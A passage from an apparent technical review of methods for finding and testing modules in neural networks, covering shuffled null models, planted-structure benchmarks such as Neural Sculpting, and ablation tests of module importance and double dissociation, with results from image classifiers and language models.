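| | Dropout | 8.45–8.63 | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| | Pruned | 8.45–8.63 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout, pruned | 8.45–8.63 | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| | Dropout and L2, pruned | 8.45–8.63 | 6.14 | 7.99 | 4 of 5 |

The perceptrons without a weight penalty gave the clearest result. Every one scored lower than all its shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. The same was true of those trained on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The differences were small, about 3% for pruned networks without dropout and 10% with it. Training and pruning lowered the score from about 10.3 to 8.88, but the shuffled copies scored 9.18, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from the weights' sizes and sparsity alone.

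Two null models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. The pruned convolutional networks were more modular than untrained networks but less modular than shuffled versions of themselves. For the VGG networks, which were trained with five methods and measured before and after pruning, only 10 of 50 measurements showed more modularity than all the shuffled versions. Nine of those 10 came from networks with both dropout and pruning.

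Some of the shuffled scores are suspiciously low. Shuffled perceptrons score 2.72 and trained ones 10.06, which would mean that training made the networks far less modular than chance. The L1 penalty may instead have left a few large weights concentrated on the same neurons, and shuffling may have scattered these weights into small, nearly detached groups, which have a low normalised cut. A null model that preserved the neurons' degrees could test this explanation.

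### Large models trained on ImageNet

Filan and colleagues also tested six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The differences and Z-scores below are calculated from their published averages and standard deviations.

| Model | Trained | Shuffled | Difference | *Z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% | −22 | 0.01 |
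| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% | −7.6 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% | −2.2 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% | about −60 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% | about −60 | 0.01 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% | −4.6 | 0.02 |

Five models scored as more modular than all 100 of their shuffled copies, and Inception-V3 scored as more modular than 99 of its copies. ResNet-18 differs most from its shuffled copies, but its Z-score is the closest to zero because its copies' scores varied much more than those of the other models' copies. Inception-V3 looks the most modular by its raw score, but its shuffled copies score almost the same, so nearly all of that modularity comes from the architecture and the sizes of the weights.

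It is unclear why these models passed the test when most of the CIFAR-10 networks failed it. The two groups differ in data and training, and there was only one trained copy of each ImageNet model.

### Tasks with separable parts

If modules arise because parts of a network compute different things, a task with separable parts should produce more of them. To test this, Filan and colleagues built a dataset called "halves", in which each input was two narrow images side by side. In one version, both images belonged to the same class. In the other, the classes were independent and the network had to output the sum of the two class numbers modulo 10, so it could process each half separately before combining the results.

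With digits, the pruned perceptrons' advantage over their shuffles grew from 0.11 in the same-class version to 0.72 in the sum version. With clothing images, it grew only from 0.35 to 0.41, and the raw score was slightly worse. The "stack" datasets used the same idea for convolutional networks but put the two images in separate input channels. Only 4 of 40 measurements on these datasets beat all the shuffles, and all 4 were on the sum version before pruning.

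Another experiment used images of random noise with random labels. Perceptrons that could not learn the labels were no more modular than untrained networks before pruning, and no more modular than their own shuffled versions after pruning. When the dataset was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more modular than their shuffled versions, with an average score of 8.75 against 9.15 (lower is more modular). Modularity therefore seems to come from learning and not from gradient descent alone. But the difference was about as large as for networks trained on real digits, so being more modular than shuffled versions does not show that a network's modules correspond to meaningful parts of a task.

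The 2020 precursor, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, divided each network into four modules and compared it with 320 shuffles. Without dropout, only one of ten perceptrons trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images was more modular than all its shuffles, and five were less modular than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more modular than all their shuffles. The paper described even the successful networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

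### Near-zero cuts and the decision to retrain

Filan and colleagues retrained some networks with an L2 penalty because tiny disconnected groups had brought the networks' cuts close to zero. This selects networks by their cut values, the quantity under study, and the paper doesn't mention filtering the shuffled copies the same way.

The rule also catches only extreme cases. When a network is divided into 12 modules, a small group adds nearly 1 to the normalised cut if its edges are random and nothing if it is detached. Two or three detached groups could therefore explain the drop from 10.25 to 8.05 in the small convolutional networks with an L2 penalty. A better approach is to set aside tiny detached groups in both the trained and null networks before clustering, and to report the size of every module.

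Even a well-separated module may have no distinct function. Filan's thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, reports that only some of the groups found by clustering were important to the network's performance and consistent in what they responded to.

### A checklist for a reportable result

1. Describe the graph, the score, the search algorithm and the number of modules or the resolution parameter.
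2. Compare the score with those of untrained networks and shuffled copies, using the same search for all of them. Add a null model that keeps degrees if some neurons have much stronger connections than others.
3. Give the p-value, the number of null networks, the Z-score and the raw difference.
4. Give the average and lowest adjusted Rand index over at least ten search seeds, and the same figures for the null networks.
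5. Repeat the analysis on several training runs where possible, and report how many passed.
6. List the module sizes and any detached groups, and state how many networks were excluded and why.

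## Trying the method on networks whose parts are known

A network can score higher on modularity than every null model even if the search put the boundaries between its modules in the wrong places. To check whether a method finds the right boundaries, researchers test it on networks with planted structure, meaning modules they built in themselves.

### Why the structure has to be planted

Comparing the modules with existing labels, such as the image class each neuron responds to most, is a poor alternative test. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) explain why in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*. A mismatch may mean that the algorithm failed, but it may also mean that the network has no communities, that the labels have nothing to do with its connections, or that the modules and the labels reflect different aspects of its structure.

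One example is a much-studied graph of the 34 members of a karate club that split into two factions. Researchers often judge an algorithm by whether it finds the factions. But under a standard block model, the most likely division into two groups separates leaders from followers, which is also a reasonable way to describe the club.

Researchers can train a neural network on a function they designed to have separate parts, but training won't necessarily keep those parts separate in the weights. If a method then fails to find them, they may not be there. Researchers can instead build modules into the network's wiring, which guarantees that the modules exist but not that they do separate jobs.

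### Separate networks inside one network

For the simplest case, Watanabe and colleagues built three networks with no links between them, each with two hidden layers and 15 units per layer. They drew the weights at random and deleted those between −1 and 1, about two-thirds of them. They then generated 5,000 examples from the three networks and trained a new network on these examples with an L1 penalty.

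Their block model found three communities in every layer of the new network, and matching communities in adjacent layers had more connections to each other than to the other communities. To check what each community did, the researchers replaced one input at a time with its average value and measured the change in the community's activity. They also replaced each community's activity with its average and measured the change in the outputs. Each community belonged to one of the three planted networks.

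This test is about as easy as possible, because the parts share no inputs and the penalty removes connections that serve no purpose. Standard methods can still fail on fairly easy cases. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to steer an agent around a grid, with a penalty on long connections that pushed the neurons into separate groups for each axis of movement. The groups were visible in a diagram of the network, but standard Louvain split them into smaller pieces that spanned too few layers. Soligo and colleagues attribute the splitting to the layered wiring and to inputs that connect to many neurons.

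Their version of Louvain leaves out the inputs at first. It then merges neighbouring modules whenever this raises the sum of the modules' isolation and their agreement with modules found from correlated activity. Merging improved isolation by 17% and agreement by 34% on average, which is unsurprising because the step is designed to increase their sum. The new version also found the groups visible in the diagrams, which is better evidence that it works.

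A good test also includes networks without the planted groups. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) divided the neurons of recurrent networks into two groups in advance. It trained some of the networks to minimise how much the activity of one group reveals about the other, then searched for communities in the correlations between neurons. The communities matched the two groups almost perfectly in these networks (normalised mutual information of 0.926) and hardly at all in the others (0.018). The other networks may still have had communities, but any they had were unrelated to the chosen groups.

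### Parts that ordinary training does not reveal

It is harder to recover parts that feed into one another. *Neural Sculpting*, by Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), used Boolean functions, which turn input bits into output bits through gates such as AND and OR. The researchers planted sub-functions, groups of gates that together do one job, with one or both of two properties:

- **Input-separable:** two sub-functions take their inputs from different places.
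- **Reused:** two or more later gates use the sub-function's output.

They first trained ordinary networks until they made no errors, then looked for the planted structure in the weights. One task had four inputs and four outputs. The outputs *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> depended only on *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, while *y*<sub>3</sub> and *y*<sub>4</sub> depended only on *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub>. To measure the link between an input *i* and an output *j*, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path and added up the products:

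π(*i*, *j*) = Σ<sub>paths</sub> Π |*w*|.

If the weights reflected the task, π would be smaller between the two halves than within them. The tests covered networks with one, two and three hidden layers, with 24, 36 or 48 neurons per layer. The difference was statistically significant at every width in networks with one hidden layer, but at none of the widths in networks with two or three.

The measure may be part of the problem. A network that makes no errors must give the right value of *y*<sub>3</sub> whatever *x*<sub>1</sub> is, so the influences of *x*<sub>1</sub> along different paths must roughly cancel. If *x*<sub>1</sub> affects *y*<sub>3</sub> through two active paths with products of +2 and −2, the net effect is zero, but π is 4. The two halves may therefore be separate in what the network computes but not in the sizes of its weights, which are all that most weight graphs record.

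The second task had four inputs and 16 outputs, and its planted function passed through three gates and then through two. A network with hidden layers of three and two neurons could learn it. Wider networks spread the computation across more neurons, and the number that accounted for 90% of the path weight stayed close to the full width of each layer.

### Pruning the network until the parts show

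Patil and colleagues therefore pruned the networks. Removing only connections revealed the input-separable parts, and in the reuse task it usually reduced the second hidden layer to the two neurons needed. But it didn't reduce the first to three. They suspect that the early rounds take a few connections from every neuron, leaving none with enough connections to compute the shared sub-function. Their full method removes neurons first:

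1. Train the network and score each hidden neuron by |*a* · ∂*L*/∂*a*|, which estimates how much the loss *L* would change if the neuron's activation *a* were zero.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring neurons and retrain. Repeat until the accuracy drops, then go back one round and continue in smaller steps.
3. Remove the connections with the smallest weights in the same way.
4. List the later neurons that each neuron can reach, and cluster neurons in the same layer that have similar lists.
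5. Merge two clusters in adjacent layers if the connections between them make up at least a fraction δ of those leaving the first cluster and of those entering the second.

For example, suppose a cluster sends 10 connections to the next layer, and 9 of them go to a cluster that receives 12 in total. The two fractions are 0.90 and 0.75, so the clusters merge if δ is 0.6 but not if it is 0.9.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, also found that sparsity makes weights specialise in parts of a task. They trained networks on five arithmetic rules, such as *a* + *b*, *ab* and the composite *a*(*a* + *b*), then silenced each weight in turn to see which rules it affected. Their score is higher when each important weight matters mainly for one rule. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty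 and 0.88 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. The first hidden layer remained much less specialised, perhaps because all the rules use the same inputs.

Pruning with retraining changes the network. Patil and colleagues retrained after every round, tried up to 70 combinations of step sizes, and kept the sparsest result. The modules they found are evidence about the task and the pruned network, but the original network may not have had them, which is a serious limitation for understanding an existing model.

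### What Neural Sculpting recovered

Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials per task, using three widths, three depths and four random seeds. On the Boolean tasks, they recovered a sub-function more often when more outputs reused it, and less often when it shared more of its inputs with another sub-function.

They then used images of handwritten digits. In the easier task, the network received two digits side by side and had ten outputs for each. The method found two completely separate modules in 33 of the 36 trials. Unlike the sum version of Filan and colleagues' "halves" dataset, this task never requires the network to combine the two images, so it resembles Watanabe and colleagues' independent networks.

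In the harder task, the network saw two images of digits from 0 to 7 and had to compute three Boolean functions of the digits' three-bit representations. The method usually found a module for each of the three output functions, but it found separate modules for the two images only in deeper networks. It rarely succeeded in the middle layers, however deep the network was, and often put all the neurons there into one module. A map of the modules would be most useful in these layers, because an interpreter already knows the inputs and outputs.

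### Why depth and thresholds affect recovery

A layer can carry out roughly one level of gates, so a network needs enough layers to keep the levels separate. One Boolean task had five levels, counting the inputs and outputs. Two input-separable sub-functions fed a third, and two output sub-functions reused its result. The method could find all of these parts in networks with at least five layers. In shallower networks, it still found the two input-separable sub-functions but merged the rest into one module.

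The merged module may be correct. A shallow network has to compute the same function in fewer steps, so it uses a denser graph in which the later parts may not exist separately. Even in deeper networks, many of the trials that Patil and colleagues counted as failures had recovered a different but valid graph of the same function, with two to six extra connections. Peel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, because processes with different true communities can produce the same graph.

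The success rates also depend on settings that the researchers changed between the two kinds of task. They set δ to 0.9 for the Boolean functions and 0.6 for the digits. They also lowered the threshold on their version of the modularity score from −0.2 to −0.3. This threshold helps decide whether a layer has several clusters. Someone studying an unfamiliar network would not know which values to use, and in the example above, δ alone decides whether two clusters form one module.

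Planted structure is useful for choosing settings. When Patil and colleagues compared ways of choosing the number of clusters, two recovered the planted structure in 99% of cases and two others in only 49%. But they made this comparison on the same four Boolean tasks they used for their first results, so those tasks can't show how well the chosen settings work on new tasks.

### Known modules without separate jobs

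Béna and Goodman planted structure in the wiring instead, so they knew the correct partition of their two-digit network from the start. The first version of their study measured in three ways how far each of the two sub-networks specialised in its own digit:

- **Retraining:** freeze a sub-network, retrain only its output connections, and see how well it can name each digit.
- **Weight masks:** find the 5% of weights that are best at naming one digit, and count how many are in each sub-network.
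- **Correlation:** check how similar a sub-network's activity remains when one digit stays the same and the other changes.

The first two measures can find abilities that training did not create. Retraining all the output connections gave excellent results even when the sub-network's recurrent weights were random, so Béna and Goodman passed the sub-network's output through a bottleneck of five neurons. Weight masks can also find working sub-networks in random networks, so Béna and Goodman checked that the masks worked substantially better in trained networks.

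The retraining and correlation measures stayed low until *Q* passed 0.49. The mask measure rose gradually from the start, but only slightly until *Q* reached about 0.4. At *Q* = 0.35, all three showed little or no specialization. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise reports that training networks to have well-separated clusters of weights did not give the modules meaningful roles.

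The published version replaced the mask measure with ablation and calculated specialisation from the gap between a module's scores on the two digits. Suppose a reader can use each module to name its own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 73%. Guessing gives 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.7. Specialisation is only 0.2 because each module also carries a lot of information about the other digit.

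The published version also examines when modules specialise. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of links between the modules. This helps explain why *Q* is a poor guide, since it depends on the fraction of possible links that are present. At *Q* = 0.49, two modules of 100 neurons have about 100 links in each direction, while two modules of 25 have about six. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered more, and the modules specialised if one alone was too small to recognise both digits. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because each module's own digit then gave information about the other's.

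Specialisation also changed while the network processed an input. When the modules had many links between them, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy images, it kept falling as the modules exchanged more information. When the digits appeared at different times, both modules at first specialised in whichever digit was visible. A measurement at a single moment could therefore give the wrong impression of what a module does.

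These results come from small networks with only two modules. Béna and Goodman also point out that they measured specialisation only in the modules they had wired, so they could have missed a specialised group of neurons spread across both.

### What a planted test says about an unknown network

A method that recovers planted modules can find that kind of structure in that kind of network. If it misses them, its failure to find modules elsewhere is only weak evidence that none exist.

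The same tasks can give opposite results in networks with different activation functions. Saha and colleagues found no double dissociation between sets of neurons in networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the same two tasks and the same way of assigning neurons gave an index of 0.59. A method that worked on planted tasks in softplus networks could therefore miss the same separation in tanh networks, where it lies in mixtures of neurons.

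How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how often the method finds modules that are there and how often it reports modules that are not. The table is for someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has a certain kind of module. The 92% detection rate comes from the two-digit task (33 out of 36), and the other rates are hypothetical.

| Detects real modules | Reports false ones | Chance of modules if the method finds them | Chance of modules if it finds none |
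|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| 92% | 50% | 65% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |

If a method detects modules only 20% of the time when they exist, finding none barely changes the odds that a network has them. A method with a high detection rate can still often report modules that don't exist, so tests also need networks with no planted modules. Patil and colleagues included one such test, a task in which every part depended on every other, and their method usually found a single module.

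These rates apply only to networks similar to the ones in the test. Peel and colleagues prove that every method is equally accurate when averaged over all possible community-detection problems. A method can still be better for a particular class of networks, so the planted cases should match the target in architecture, size, training and how the graph is built. Such a match is difficult to achieve for language models. The transformer Shi and colleagues tested had only two attention blocks and 32-dimensional activations, compared with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B.

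## Testing by ablation whether modules do distinct jobs

Nobody planted the modules in an ordinary trained network, so researchers have no correct partition to compare theirs with. They can still switch off a module and measure what the network loses. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a module has a job of its own:

- **Importance:** removing the module lowers the network's performance.
- **Coherence:** the module's neurons respond to related inputs.
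- **Selectivity:** removing the module harms one job more than others.
- **Double dissociation:** removing either of two modules harms its own job and spares the other's.

A module can be important without having its own job, for example if every signal passes through it. Coherence is measured without ablation, so it cannot show that the network uses what the neurons respond to. Selectivity can be misleading if one job is more fragile than another. If any damage lowers accuracy by 30 points on a hard job and 2 points on an easy one, every module will seem to specialise in the hard job. A double dissociation rules this out, because it requires one of the two removals to harm the easy job more than the hard one.

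### Comparing modules with random groups

Removing random neurons also does damage, and the amount and kind depend on how many are removed and from where. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set some of language models' parameters to zero and classified the errors by the symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to early layers disproportionately caused errors of grammar and meaning, while damage to late-middle layers caused more phonological errors and problems with fluency. Two modules could therefore seem to do different jobs only because they are at different depths, so a fair control for each module is the same number of random neurons from the same layer.

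Hod and colleagues used this control on image classifiers:

1. Divide the network by spectral clustering, into 32 modules for ImageNet models and 16 for smaller ones.
2. Split each module into pieces, one per layer.
3. Ablate each piece and record how much the accuracy falls.
4. Do the same for 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer.
5. Rank the piece among the 20 groups by the damage it does.

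A piece no different from a random group would rank first one time in 20. To combine the ranks, Hod and colleagues converted each rank *r* to *p* = (*r* − 0.5)/20, which is 0.025 for first place and 0.975 for last. They then calculated the Fisher statistic over all *n* pieces:

*F* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*.

*F* averages 0.98 if the pieces are no different from random groups. It would be 3.69 if every piece ranked first.

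Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so an additional effect measure averages 2*x*/(*x* + μ) over the pieces, where *x* is the damage from removing a piece and μ is the average damage from its random controls. A value of 1 means the two amounts of damage are equal.

Hod and colleagues measured selectivity as the difference in harm between the image class most affected by the ablation and the one least affected. They measured coherence by optimising an image to activate the whole piece as strongly as possible. A high total activation suggests that the neurons respond to related things, since one image can excite them all. The table gives the results for modules found in the weights of the whole network.

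| Network | Importance (*F*) | Importance (effect) | Class selectivity (*F*) | Coherence (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | not tested |

In all five networks, the pieces were significantly more important than expected by chance. In VGG-16, the effect of 1.21 means that removing a piece does about one and a half times as much damage as removing a random group of neurons. But VGG-16's score for class selectivity, 0.49, is far below the chance level, so removing one of its pieces harmed classes more evenly than removing random neurons did.

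The modules may still have specialised jobs that cut across classes, such as detecting fur, which would matter for dozens of animals. The coherence scores fit this idea, but the effect is small. The best image for a piece of VGG-16 excited it only about 9% more than the best image for a random group did. The clearest example of a meaningful job comes from perceptrons trained on the "halves" dataset to add two digits shown side by side. Almost all the groups in their first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups.

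In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop version of this work, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) concluded that image classifiers are often "highly clusterable and locally specialized". There is good evidence that the modules are important, but only one of the five networks showed specialisation by class.

### Important pieces among ordinary ones

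In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, *F* is well above chance for importance, while the effect measure is well below 1. Both can be true because the logarithm in *F* gives the most weight to pieces that rank near the top. Suppose that four of ten pieces rank first among their controls and the other six rank last. Then

*F* = (4 × 3.69 + 6 × 0.03)/10 ≈ 1.49,

even though most of the pieces matter less than any random group. If the four do three times the average damage of their controls and the six do a quarter of it, their effects are 1.5 and 0.4, and the average effect is 0.84.

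The effect measure also understates very important pieces, because it cannot exceed 2 however much damage a piece does. In the example, the plain average of *x*/μ is 1.35, so the pieces do more damage than random groups on average even though the effect measure is below 1. A report should therefore include the whole distribution of damage. Hod and colleagues recommend using their method to screen for groups worth closer study, and note that it does not identify what a group does.

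### Other reasons a module might seem important

Redundancy could be one reason that ablating a module does more damage than ablating a random group of neurons. If several neurons detect the same thing, clustering tends to put them in one module, so ablating the module removes every copy. Ablating a random group usually leaves some copies in place.

Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. First, modules found from correlated activations should contain more duplicates than modules found from weights, yet they were not reliably more important. Second, they trained VGG networks without regularisation, which should reduce redundancy, and reported that importance and coherence often increased. The second argument is hard to assess because the paper's tables give identical figures for the ablation and visualisation tests on these networks, so at least one set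 is probably a copying error.

Strong connections are another possible explanation. Neurons with large weights may matter more whatever module they belong to, and the random groups match a module's size and layer but not its total edge weight. Controls with a similar total edge weight would test this.

Neither weight graphs nor activation graphs were clearly better overall, which is surprising because weight graphs use no data. Weight graphs gave the higher importance score in VGG-16 (2.54 against 1.89), and activation graphs gave the higher one in the small convolutional network (1.73 against 1.29). Activation graphs also scored much higher for coherence in the CIFAR-10 network (2.34 against 1.46), but this is partly due to how they are built, because they group neurons that respond together.

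All these tests ablated only the part of a module in one layer at a time, so they do not show what happens when a whole module is removed, or whether a module could work without the others. Shilov and colleagues later tested whole communities in Llama for both necessity and sufficiency.

### Double dissociations, and what they leave open

The standard example of a double dissociation comes from neurology. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes how damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and how damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

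Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for something similar in individual weights. They argued that neurons may be mere "wires", so two computations could pass through the same neuron but use different weights. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps only the weights needed for a chosen job. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest.

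One of their networks, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), had to add two separate pairs of numbers, with answers from 0 to 99. With the mask for the first pair, it got 100% of the first sums right and 1% of the second, the rate expected from guessing. With that mask inverted, it got 2% of the first sums right and 100% of the second. The mask for the second pair gave the opposite pattern.

This is an almost perfect double dissociation, but both sets of weights do addition, which the network learned twice instead of reusing. A double dissociation can therefore occur between two copies of the same function that differ only in their inputs.

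Csordás and colleagues also found weights in image classifiers that mattered almost exclusively for one class. Without the weights for "airplane", the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships. This is compatible with the results of Hod and colleagues, because Csordás and colleagues used masks to search for class-specific weights, while Hod and colleagues clustered without information about classes. *Break It Down* (2023) used masks to look for separate subroutines within a task and found them in some combinations of architecture and task but not in others.

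Silencing neurons chosen by their responses can also cause selective damage. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, researchers silenced the face-selective units in the first five layers of a vision network. Responses to faces in the sixth layer then fell sharply compared with responses to other categories. The units were therefore functionally linked across layers, even though the researchers had chosen them by their responses and not their connections.

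Even a strong double dissociation does not prove that a network consists of separate parts, and *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a long literature showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks without separable components. Suppose 100 neurons contribute to two jobs. The first contributes 1 unit to job 1 and 100 to job 2, the next contributes 2 and 99, and so on up to 100 and 1. No boundary divides these neurons into groups, but removing the last 20 takes away 36% of the contributions to job 1 and only 4% of those to job 2, and removing the first 20 does the reverse.

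Researchers who ablate only the most specialised neurons will find a double dissociation even when specialisation varies gradually across neurons. To tell this gradual variation from two distinct groups, they also need to examine the neurons that fall between the extremes.

### Rotated directions instead of neurons

The tests so far could also miss separate jobs if each neuron carries a mixture of them. Saha and colleagues therefore ask whether a change of axes can separate two jobs. They allow three kinds of change, each of which includes the one before it:

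- **Permutation:** reorder the neurons without mixing them.
- **Rotation:** mix the neurons but keep all lengths and angles.
- **Bounded linear map:** also allow stretching and skewing, with a limit on how unequal the stretching can be.

For a chosen pair of tasks, they train the map so that one block of the new coordinates is enough to perform task A and another to perform task B. A third block, the residual, holds everything else. To ablate a block, they apply the map at every time step, set the block to zero, reverse the map and let the network continue.

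They measure the result with a double dissociation index:

index = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger collateral drop).

An intended drop is the loss of accuracy on the task whose block they removed, and a collateral drop is the loss on the other task. One of their experiments shows how this works. A recurrent network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue tells it which of the two to report. These are the average accuracies after ablation with a linear map:

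| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. This is a strong result, because guessing gives 50% and even a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37. Index values are therefore not directly comparable between tasks with different chance levels. The last row shows that the two jobs are not self-contained, since both rely on activity in the residual.

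Permutations and rotations gave an index close to zero on this task. A rotation can fail to separate two signals whose directions are not at right angles. Suppose signal *a* lies along (1, 0) and signal *b* along (0.8, 0.6). Setting the first coordinate to zero removes *a*, but it also reduces *b* to 60% of its strength. A linear map can use *a* and *b* as the coordinates, so that removing one leaves the other intact.

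Rotations did help in the tanh networks described earlier, which learned 11 cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, the index rose from 0.00 for single neurons to 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a linear map. In softplus networks, where single neurons already gave 0.59, the index reached 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with a linear map.

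### Could the map create the separation?

A flexible map might produce a dissociation that has little to do with how the network works, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the index never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. On the motion and colour task, maps trained on the correct answers averaged 0.26, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching.

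These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the result, but the limit on flexibility is still important. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm perfectly with any network. In its experiments, alignment was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights.

The size of the effect is somewhat less certain, because the index of 0.47 is the best result across all the block sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried. They also started the linear maps from trained rotations and kept the version with the largest intended drops, which favours the more flexible method. An average over settings would better indicate what to expect in a new network.

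An ablation might also change the output through a dormant pathway, one that does not affect the output in normal use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing a few directions can do this. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports such effects in unmodified models on natural tasks, even when the change is no larger than the natural difference between two inputs. Both papers studied swapping activity from one input into another, but setting a block to zero can also put the network into a state it would never normally reach. The random maps do not fully address this concern, because training might select directions that activate a dormant pathway.

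The method also requires someone to name the two functions in advance, so it can show that known functions are separable but does not discover modules. Saha and colleagues report results for three of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 tasks, and each pair has its own map. These maps might not fit together into one division of the network, and the paper leaves divisions into more than two functions for future work.

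For vision and language models, the evidence comes from retrieval rather than ablation. Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate the content of an image from its style, then looked up each image's nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7 when the map was a rotation and 1.1 when it was a permutation. Grammar and meaning separated similarly in GPT-2 XL. In the ResNet models, however, no map separated style much.

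Successful retrieval shows that the information is present in a block, but the model may not use it there. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a standard regression method found single directions that explained about 77% of the variance in each signal's strength, yet removing any one of these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues suggest testing whether removing the content block impairs object recognition but not judgements of texture.

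### Evidence that neurons can be the right units

Recent results from much larger models suggest that models use separate neurons for some jobs. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they used attribution to select the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons, counting only those that supported the correct answer. They then ablated these neurons while the model performed each of the other tasks, testing 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks.

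The researchers ablated each neuron by giving it the value it would have on a slightly different problem with a different answer. For example, the neurons might receive their values for "86 + 16" while the model worked on "86 + 15". They chose this over setting neurons to zero because a neuron may never be zero in normal use, and the model might fail for that reason alone. In one of the models, they also tried zeros and average values, and the pattern was the same.

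| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Over all pairs, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them. The difference was significant for every domain except social reasoning. Language and formal reasoning showed a clear double dissociation, because removing the neurons for either one did little harm outside that domain.

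Shared vocabulary could explain part of the pattern, because tasks in the same domain use similar words. Han and colleagues found that the overlap between tasks' neurons carried information beyond prompt similarity. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

The boundaries between these groups are blurry. On average, two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of the neurons selected for either. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 5% of neurons in one model instead of the top 0.1%, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. This could mean that there are small specialised groups among many general neurons, or that specialisation is gradual, as in the example of 100 neurons. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also isolated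 components for functions such as grammatical fluency, but found the resulting impairments highly entangled.

Han and colleagues used named tasks to select neurons, and Saha and colleagues used them to select directions, so neither study tests whether clustering a graph would find the same groups. Their results are compatible because they looked at different parts of the models. Han and colleagues studied the hidden neurons inside MLPs, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This favours computations that line up with individual neurons. For language models, Saha and colleagues used the output of a late layer, averaged over tokens. In a transformer, that output is the residual stream, where little favours one set of axes over another.

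### If a neuron graph shows no modules

A change of axes can hide modules completely from a weight graph. Suppose a linear layer multiplies one signal, *a*, by 3 and passes on another signal, *b*, unchanged. With one neuron per signal, the weight matrix is

| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 |

and the graph has two separate modules. Now suppose that the neurons in both layers carry (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 instead. The same computation then has the matrix

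| | (*a* + *b*)/√2 | (*a* − *b*)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| (*a* + *b*)/√2 | 2 | 1 |
| (*a* − *b*)/√2 | 1 | 2 |

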